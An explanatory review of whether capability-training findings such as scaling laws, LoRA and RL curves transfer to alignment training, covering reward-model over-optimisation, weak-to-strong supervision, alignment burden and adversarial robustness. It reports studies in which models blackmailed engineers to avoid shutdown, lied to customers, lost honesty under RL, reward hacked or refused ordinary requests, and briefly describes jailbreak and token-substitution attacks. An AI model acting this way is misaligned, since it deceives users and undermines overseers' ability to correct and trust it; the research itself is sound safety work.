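# When findings about capability training are carried over to alignment training

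## Capability training, alignment training and what it means for a finding to carry over

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Chatbots, coding assistants and other AI agents run on such models. Developers use capability training to make a model better at tasks such as predicting text, solving mathematics problems or writing code. They use alignment training to change what a model tends to do, for example so that it refuses harmful requests, is honest or acts on values they have written down.

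Research on capability training has produced many findings, such as scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Researchers and developers often assume that such findings also hold for alignment training. Checking this assumption takes care because the two kinds of training use mostly the same methods and "alignment" can mean several things.

### The stages of training

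Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next. Formally, training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in full for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The purpose of pretraining is usually capability, as it was for these models, but alignment can start this early too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests a method that begins to instil values at the first token.

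Midtraining comes after pretraining and has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and the later stages. The data is typically more specialised than in pretraining, and there is more of it than in fine-tuning. The training signal is usually still next-token prediction. The Olmo developers spent 100 billion tokens on midtraining to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then added a phase of training on long documents. Other groups use midtraining for alignment. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on 41 million tokens of synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec, a text setting out how the developer wants the model to behave.

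In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses. The formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show that SFT maximises log-probability as pretraining does, but only for the response tokens, given the prompt. The examples alone therefore determine whether SFT is capability training, as with worked solutions to mathematics problems, or alignment training, as with polite refusals of harmful requests. Many developers mix both kinds of example in one dataset.

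In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of imitating examples, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the language model to score well with that reward model. This suits qualities that no program can check, such as tone or harmlessness. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, places RLHF after its capability stages because responses had grown longer without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. It uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human judgments. Some developers, including Olmo's, instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferred and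 rejected responses without a separate reward model.

In RL with verifiable rewards, a program grades the model's output, for example by running tests on its code or comparing its answer with a known one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of this coding model chose the method over RLHF because every one of their prompts allowed an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. Developers use verifiable rewards mostly to train capabilities, because few values can be checked by a program.

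Training after pretraining is therefore not the same as alignment training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that used a pipeline of SFT and verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. The order of the stages also varies. Mellum2 and Olmo finish with verifiable rewards and Rufus-Air with RLHF, so in some pipelines capability training follows whatever alignment the earlier stages produced.

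### Three targets of alignment training

A developer aligning a model may aim for any of three targets. The first is a surface behaviour, where the model does the right thing, such as refusing to give a bomb recipe, on inputs that resemble its training examples. A more ambitious target is a disposition that generalises, so that the model also does the right thing in situations its training never covered. The most demanding is a disposition that persists through further training and deliberate attempts to undo it.

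Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues measured all three at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a standard RL data mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, then compared the result with a baseline trained with the same amount of compute.

- On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.
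- On 53 independently built evaluations of deception, reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task), health advice and the like, the model beat the baseline on 44.
- After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a broad misalignment test fell by 0.08, against 0.36 for a model that had not gone through the RL stage.

The comparison in the last item is weaker than the others because its baseline had no RL. The extra persistence may therefore come from RL in general and not from the traits it rewarded.

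The three targets moved together in this case, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a customer-service agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In one dialogue, the untrained agent lies about a refund owed to a customer's bank card. After SFT on honest behaviour, it issues the refund and makes no false claim. The training worked in that dialogue, but its effects were more modest over a wider set of held-out situations. One of the models in the study lied in 21% of cases before honesty training and in 17–18% afterwards. For one version of the training, the 95% interval for the change in lying ran from a drop of 20 percentage points to a rise of 12.

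*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, which is whether the model states what it believes. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many tests described as measuring honesty in fact measure accuracy, so a developer who relies on one could easily mistake a gain in accuracy for a gain in honesty.

Training a model on situations close to the test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on many similar scenarios reduced the measured misconduct but not misalignment on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still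 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audits. The paper calls such training risky because it can hide misalignment that remains.

A model that is honest in new situations can still become dishonest later. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answers "buggy" must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward r if a checker accepts that input. A model that answers "correct" earns b without any check. On a buggy program, calling it correct is a bluff that always earns b, while the honest answer earns p × r on average, where p is the model's chance of finding a valid failing input. Honesty never collapsed in runs where the honest answer earned more. When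 it earned less, honesty usually collapsed, unless the model got better at finding failing inputs quickly enough for the honest answer to earn more.

The same happened on a logic task with the same structure. When the honest answer earned 92% as much reward as the bluff, the share of honest verdicts from a model with 3 billion weights fell to 4–15% in cases where bluffing was rewarded. After 160 training steps, it had recovered to at most 47%. In an easier version of the task, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity) could still recover the true answer after the collapse, so the model still encoded the truth but had stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov designed the reward to favor bluffing, so their result shows that capability-style RL can undo honesty, but not how often it does so in commercial training.

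Later training can weaken a model's safety even when it doesn't reward misconduct. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of direct jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in just 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

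### Why the line between capability and alignment is disputed

Under a common definition, a system is aligned when it does what its user intends. People who run a chess program intend it to win, so under this definition a stronger chess program is also better aligned, and almost any gain in capability counts as a gain in alignment. A narrower definition considers only what the system is trying to do. Under that definition, a chatbot that tries to give sound medical advice and gets it wrong lacks capability, while one that has the right information and withholds it to please the user is misaligned. This separates capability from alignment in principle, but in practice an evaluator sees the chatbot's answers, and a wrong answer looks much the same in either case.

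RLHF is the standard example of why capability training and alignment training are hard to separate, because it improved both capabilities and alignment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. It followed instructions better than GPT-3, including kinds of instruction that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test of common misconceptions, and produced slightly less toxic text. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF made models with 13 and 52 billion weights better at language tasks given without worked examples. It also improved the programming of models already fine-tuned on code, presumably because they followed instructions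 better. It is hard to say whether a developer who runs RLHF for these reasons is doing alignment research or product development.

However, some conflicts seen in alignment training would be odd if alignment were simply one more capability. In the Anthropic work, smaller models lost ability on many tasks, which researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax, and helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness. In *Rufus-Air*, RLHF on an unfiltered public set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts noticeably hurt other abilities, especially coding.

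Capability and alignment are also hard to separate in measurement. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlate with general capability and training compute. For example, truthfulness scores rise with capability, while scores for calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) have little relation to it, and measurements of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) correlate negatively with it. A researcher who reports that a capability finding "also holds for safety" may therefore have only measured capability again.

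An experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues suggests that capability training and alignment training are still meaningfully different. They reused the conversations from their training of beneficial traits and changed only the reward, from good behaviour to general helpfulness and instruction following. The original reward had produced significant improvements on seven of ten representative evaluations of alignment and health, while the new reward produced none. What the developer rewards therefore makes a difference beyond that of the data and the training method.

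Sorting training by its aim avoids the dispute. An RLHF run that aims at helpfulness and harmlessness then counts as both capability training and alignment training, and what matters is which of its effects a researcher measures.

### What it means for a finding to transfer

A finding about capability training relates something the developer chooses, such as model size, to a measure of success at tasks. The finding carries over if the relation still holds when the developer trains for alignment and measures alignment instead. "Still holds" can mean three things.

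A finding carries over in form if the same kind of curve appears. Suppose the error on some task falls as a power law, error = a × N^(−α), where N is the number of weights and α is the exponent. The finding carries over in form if the rate of harmful answers also falls as a power of N. It carries over in size if the constants match too, above all the exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the model cuts the error by about 19%, and with an exponent of 0.05 by about 3%. A developer who assumed the first exponent when the second was correct would expect far too much from a larger model.

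A finding transfers in practical consequence if the model size, amount of data or method it supports for capability training is also the right choice for alignment training. This can happen without the other two kinds of transfer, when a choice suits both for unrelated reasons. It can also fail to happen when the curves match exactly, because a developer may accept one error in a hundred on mathematics problems but not on requests for help with a weapon. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort that each risk requires as a power law with its own exponent, so the curves can share a form even when the right advice about scaling up is very different.

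Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small matrix product that is added to them. The rank of the update is the number of independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has about 16.8 million. Suppose that low-rank updates suffice for mathematics, meaning that accuracy rises with rank and levels off at a low rank, at the score that full fine-tuning reaches. The claim that low-rank updates also suffice for safety could mean that safety also levels off as the rank grows (form), that it does so at the same rank (size), or that a developer who wants a safe model should choose LoRA at low rank (practical consequence).

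*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) supports the practical claim for one target, refusal. In models with 7 to 14 billion weights, LoRA training on refusals made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved most of their reasoning ability, and rank 1 was enough. But refusal is a surface behaviour, and the advice might be wrong for dispositions. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research group FAR.AI, proposes that the tight constraint of a low-rank update could push a model towards a broad change of personality where ordinary training would teach it a specific skill. If this conjecture is correct, using the low rank that saves money in mathematics training would also affect the personality that alignment training produces.

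### Why researchers borrow findings from capability training

Capability is easier to score than alignment. A program can mark a million mathematics answers overnight. The main results table for Olmo's flagship model lists sixteen benchmarks, covering mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but none for safety. Alignment tests are rarely as simple as marking answers. To test for deception, OpenAI picks real conversations that tend to provoke it, has the model write the next turn, and gives the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) to a second model that checks for signs of deception. Each step takes computation and can introduce errors.

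Full-scale runs are also too expensive to repeat for every question. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on pretraining, midtraining and training on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues therefore made many decisions using small models. Even for capability, small models often score no better than chance, so the team had to group related tasks and devise substitute measures to get informative results. An alignment team deciding how much data to use, or at which stage to use it, can run its own small-model experiments or adopt the answer capability researchers already have.

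The capability experiments also cover a far wider range. Canale notes in a literature review that some trends in prediction error span more than seven orders of magnitude, whereas most comparisons of safety across model sizes involve two to five sizes and many stop at 70 billion weights. Canale also looked for earlier work that directly measured how the effort of holding a model to a fixed safety target grows with the model's size, and found none.

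## Scaling laws for learning and optimising human preferences

The best-established finding about capability training is that pretraining follows scaling laws. Similar laws could appear in RLHF, both when fitting the reward model and when training the language model against it.

### Predictable curves in capability training

Pretraining loss is the average of −log P per token, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law in the number of weights N, the amount of training data D and the compute C. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.076 for N and 0.095 for D, so doubling the weights lowers the loss by only about 5%, and multiplying them by ten lowers it by about 16%. A developer can fit the law on small models and use it to estimate the loss of a large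 one before paying to train it.

A later version of the law combines model size N and dataset size D in one formula for the loss, L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β. Here a, b, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty in language that no model can remove.

Developers can also use such a formula to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, but the early studies disagreed on the split. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that model size N grow with compute C as C^0.73, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the weights and only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) summarises their result, that the two should grow roughly equally, or about 3.2 times each. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the disagreement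 to the weights that turn tokens into vectors, which Hoffmann's group counted and Kaplan's did not. Both groups found power laws but gave developers very different advice, so even within capability training, the form of a law can carry over from one study to another when its practical consequences do not.

For RL with verifiable rewards, the curve has another shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the share of mathematics problems a model solves. That share cannot exceed 1, and an S-shaped curve fitted it more reliably than a power law:

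R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that it approaches during training. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times C_mid gives 75% of the gain and nine times gives 90%. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first half of the run. The second half followed the prediction closely.

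Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas changes such as reordering the problems mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

These predictions concern new problems of the same kind as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training mixture and the subject of the test. They also trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

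*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives two general reasons to doubt that pretraining scaling laws apply to RL. An RL system learns from its own behaviour, so its data change as it learns, and designers often choose rewards by rules of thumb. The second reason seems especially relevant to RLHF, where the reward is a model's estimate of what people want.

### How reward models improve with scale

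A reward model assigns each response a number r. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the reward model to give more probability to the choices people actually made. The resulting loss is much like that of pretraining, so a scaling law is at least possible.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, looked for a scaling law using far more data than human annotators could supply. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on these pairs and measured the loss on three kinds of separate test sets.

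- Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that looks good but contains a planted error, is incomplete or strays off topic. The loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes.
- Objective tests have a correct answer, in areas such as coding, mathematics and science. The smallest model improved on none of the six tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six.
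- Subjective tests ask which response was preferred by chatbot users, by trained annotators or by GPT-4. More training data did not steadily lower the loss at any size, and the two larger models scored about the same.

This split matters for teaching values because preference modelling scaled worst on subjective judgements, where developers need it most. Such judgements include whether a reply is too blunt and whether advice leaves the user enough freedom to decide. Wang and colleagues note that rules and verifiers now cover most objective tasks, while reward models remain indispensable for subjective ones.

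The reason the subjective curves were flat is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the cause. People often favour longer responses, and a reward model learns this first. Early in training, theirs was right 82% of the time when people had chosen the longer response and only 57% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, which can lower its score on tests whose annotators like long answers. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model generally did better than the middle one. But more data still did not help, and the correction barely changed the results on the test labelled by trained annotators, so style is at most part of the explanation.

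Disagreement between annotators could also partly explain a flat curve. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair of responses, no model can predict their choices correctly more than 60% of the time, and the irreducible loss is high. The flat curve would then reflect the labels rather than a weakness of the reward model. A developer who wants to teach values would still have a problem, because collecting more votes does not settle which side of a disagreement the model should take. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective judgements depends more on better annotation than on more data.

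The narrow subject matter of StackExchange seems a less likely cause. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on the site's mathematics board and one trained on the whole site both predicted chatbot users' choices with about 63% accuracy.

### Over-optimisation

The second step of RLHF departs further from the pretraining pattern. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and the developer fits it to a limited number of comparisons. Suppose the longer response was usually better in those comparisons, so the reward model learned to reward length. Optimising against it at first produces fuller answers, which people like. If optimisation continues, the language model writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, and people find them tedious. The reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

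Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which were used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. The team then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the true reward.

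They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In RL, the proxy's score changes the model's weights. In both cases, the researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of log(P_new/P_start), where P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the optimised and starting models give to a response. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

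- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted coefficients, not exponents. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation raises the true reward, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it.

Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of responses:

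| Responses to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, best-of-n gives its highest reward when n is 147. Choosing the best of 24 million responses would give a result no better, on average, than the model's first response. In general, the best-of-n reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reward in the RL formula falls more gradually, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. However, RL uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using d to compare the two methods.

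The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. Its coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In this sense, preference optimisation has scaling laws that are useful for prediction. But more optimisation eventually makes the result worse, whereas in pretraining more compute, used well, keeps lowering the loss. A developer who watches only the proxy's score may not notice the decline, because that score can keep rising.

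Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up uses a reward model in place of people, so it cannot measure any difference between human labels and what people really want. They warn that the laws may break down for language models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality. Correcting for response length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

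Collecting fresh comparisons helps more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β·d·log k to the true reward. By this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model of 410 million weights and simulated labels. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, and it shrank most when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. For most versions of the method, the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

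Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In this theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Because the smaller term sets the limit, a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising early, and K should grow only as the logarithm of M.

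The theory's account of data was tested on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak reward. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%.

The experiment clearly rules out a gain that grows in proportion to M or to its square root. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. None of the four formulas compared was of the kind used for pretraining, in which the remaining shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to a small power of the amount of data. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human preferences or actual RL training.

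### Adding models, compute and prompts to RLHF

These laws describe optimisation against a given reward model. Developers also want to know whether RLHF as a whole improves as they put more resources into it. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models, with language models of 9 to 200 billion weights, and concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining.

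Larger language models gained less from training against a reward model. When the reward model had 32 billion parameters, the average gain on three reasoning and coding tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest language model to 1.9% for the largest. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped noticeably, but sampling 16 added little more. In runs with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising while scores on most reasoning tests levelled off early.

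Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped on reasoning, but the smaller one did better on AlignBench, which they used to measure general preferences. They suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in people's choices. This would agree with the flat subjective curves in *WorldPM*.

The shrinking gains are harder to interpret because a larger language model starts from a higher score and so may have less to learn from a given reward model. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

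Later work by Khatri and colleagues also shows that RL can benefit from far more compute when a program checks the answers. The learned reward is therefore a plausible bottleneck, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for that explanation. The researchers, at ByteDance, added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. Scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the language model's response above a reference answer that should have been very good. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward hacking.

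They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, where the model had less opportunity to game the reward, and trained on mathematics and coding first. Together, these changes raised the overall score on the first version of their test by 1.1 points for both models, which had about 25 billion and 150 billion weights. In human evaluations of the larger model, the score rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

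Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance again. A larger share also includes more prompts on which the reward is easy to game, so the drop does not show that more data is harmful in itself. Shen and colleagues take the result as a sign that good prompts are scarce.

The same study compared three kinds of reward within RLHF training. Scores improved throughout the run on tasks where a program checked the result. They improved until about step 2,800 on tasks where a reward model compared the response with a known correct answer. They improved only until about step 2,100, and then fell, on tasks where the reward model had no such answer. This last group included creative writing and role play, and would also include most questions about values.

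### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

All of these methods assume that someone can judge the responses reliably, which may stop being true as models become more capable than their supervisors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment that imitates this problem. A small model labels the data, a larger model learns from those imperfect labels, and the researchers check whether the larger model outperforms the small one. They call this weak-to-strong generalisation. It worked fairly well on standard language tasks but much less well on reward modelling, the task closest to alignment training.

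Some later methods try to improve the data used to train the strong model. For example, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares a weak model before and after its alignment training, uses the difference to generate better responses, and trains the strong model on them with SFT and then DPO.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found a problem with how researchers had measured success. They trained reward models with 8 billion weights (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion (the teachers), then tested the students on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Students that did well on their own dataset often did little or no better than their teachers on the other datasets. The training could therefore produce the right surface behaviour without a disposition that generalises.

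The proposed remedy adds a penalty when the student's internal activity drifts too far from that of the original pretrained model. In one test of helpfulness, the penalty raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But even with the penalty, one student scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

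### Whether results about helpfulness apply to safety

Most of these experiments did not focus on safety. Gao and colleagues used general instructions, Hou and colleagues used mostly reasoning problems, and Shen and colleagues tested skills such as coding and logic. Over-optimisation can still occur in safety training, because it requires only an imperfect reward model and enough optimisation against it, and a reward model for harmlessness is imperfect too. For example, if the reward model had learned that refusals are usually safe, optimisation could produce a model that refuses ordinary requests. The helpfulness experiments do not show how large the effect would be for harmlessness, since α and β may be quite different.

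*WorldPM* includes some safety tests, with mixed results. On one, the two larger models levelled off at more than 90% accuracy. On another, as training data grew, the loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Wang and colleagues explain part of this by separating requests that were really harmful from those that only sounded harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, while the loss on harmless ones rose late in training as the models became more cautious.

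Wang and colleagues also trained their largest model further on three ordinary preference datasets. Compared with starting from a standard model, this improved 23 of 24 results on objective tests but only 5 of 12 on safety tests. Several safety scores were already above 95%, which left little room to improve. The votes also came from StackExchange, where people mostly discuss technical questions, so these results may reveal more about that site than about safety data.

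Le and colleagues avoided that problem by training on comparisons about harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 on another. A second student nominally recovered 1,537% of the gap between its weak teacher and a strong model trained on the correct labels. The percentage was that large only because the gap was tiny. On that dataset, a reward model with 8 billion weights and correct labels performed almost the same as one with 1.7 billion.

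## Whether larger models are easier or harder to make safe

Larger models do better at almost every task, and pretraining scaling laws make much of the improvement predictable. People may expect the same of alignment. The optimistic view is that larger models will be safer because they better understand what people want. A more cautious view is that safety will at least change smoothly with size, so developers can study small models and extrapolate.

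Both views treat alignment as one quantity, which doesn't fit the measurements well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines incoherence, roughly the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from repeating the same mistake. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy.

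Size can also matter less than training. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety rose almost linearly with size within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, up to about 4 billion weights. But models with the same architecture and different fine-tuning often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from different developers.

### Alignment burden and its exponent

Canale proposes measuring each risk separately. The alignment burden of a risk r is the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target, such as a jailbreak that works less than 10% of the time. Canale models it as a power law with exponent α_r:

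B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

The coefficient a_r sets the overall level of effort. Effort can mean the number of distinct failures developers have to correct, the data or compute they need to correct them, or the capability the model loses in the process.

Whether scaling helps depends on how the exponent compares with the growth of the budget. If the budget grows in proportion to N, scaling helps when the exponent is below 1, because the effort takes a shrinking share of the budget, though it may still rise in absolute terms. With an exponent above 1, the share keeps growing until the developer runs out of resources or relaxes the target. If larger models also train on proportionally more data, pretraining compute grows roughly as N², and the threshold for a budget that grows at that rate is 2.

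Suppose a developer has to correct two risks. In a model with 1 billion weights, correcting the first takes 90 units, with an exponent of 0.5, and correcting the second takes 10 units, with an exponent of 1.2. The developer has 1,000 units available at that size, and this amount grows in proportion to N.

| Weights | Cost of first risk | Cost of second risk | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 90 | 10 | 10% |
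| 10 billion | 285 | 158 | 4.4% |
| 100 billion | 900 | 2,512 | 3.4% |
| 1 trillion | 2,846 | 39,811 | 4.3% |
| 10 trillion | 9,000 | 630,957 | 6.4% |

Scaling seems to help at first because the slow-growing risk makes up most of the total. Later, the other risk accounts for nearly all of it, and the share of the budget then rises without limit. In the long run, the corrected risk with the largest exponent determines the outcome, however small it was at the start. The average of the two exponents is 0.85, which would wrongly suggest that scaling helps.

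Small models can be misleading for the same reason. From the first two rows, the developer would estimate an exponent of 0.65 for the total and predict a burden of about 39,000 units at 10 trillion weights. The actual burden would be about 640,000, nearly 17 times as much.

Canale proves that this happens for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients. The exponent a developer measures at size N is the average of the individual exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the burden. That average rises with log N at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which cannot be negative. The proof assumes that burdens add up and that each follows an exact power law. If some risks level off or disappear at larger sizes, extrapolating from small models can instead overestimate the burden.

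The burden also covers only the risks that developers detect and correct, so a low burden is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Resistance to attack

Canale's first measurement uses data from an earlier experiment on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models of many sizes, mostly from the open Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same text. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam emails. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly replaces them with others that push the model towards the wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so that they would not mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

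Size alone did not reliably protect models from the attack. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the smallest model was nearly always fooled, while the one with 12 billion weights was fooled less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

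*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports an Anthropic experiment in which people tried to get harmful output from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the trend was flat for the three other types of model, including a plain language model. Three sizes are limited evidence of a trend, but the result agrees with Howe and colleagues, who found that larger Qwen models were more robust when they had already gone through safety training. Scale may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective.

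Howe and colleagues used adversarial training on models of different sizes. In each round, they attacked some training examples, added the attacked versions with the correct labels to the training data and trained the model again. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become as robust as smaller ones, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total.

Canale used these results to estimate how the compute needed to reach a target grows with model size, after registering the analysis and decision rule in advance. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary emails. All 16 training runs reached it, in models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. The compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

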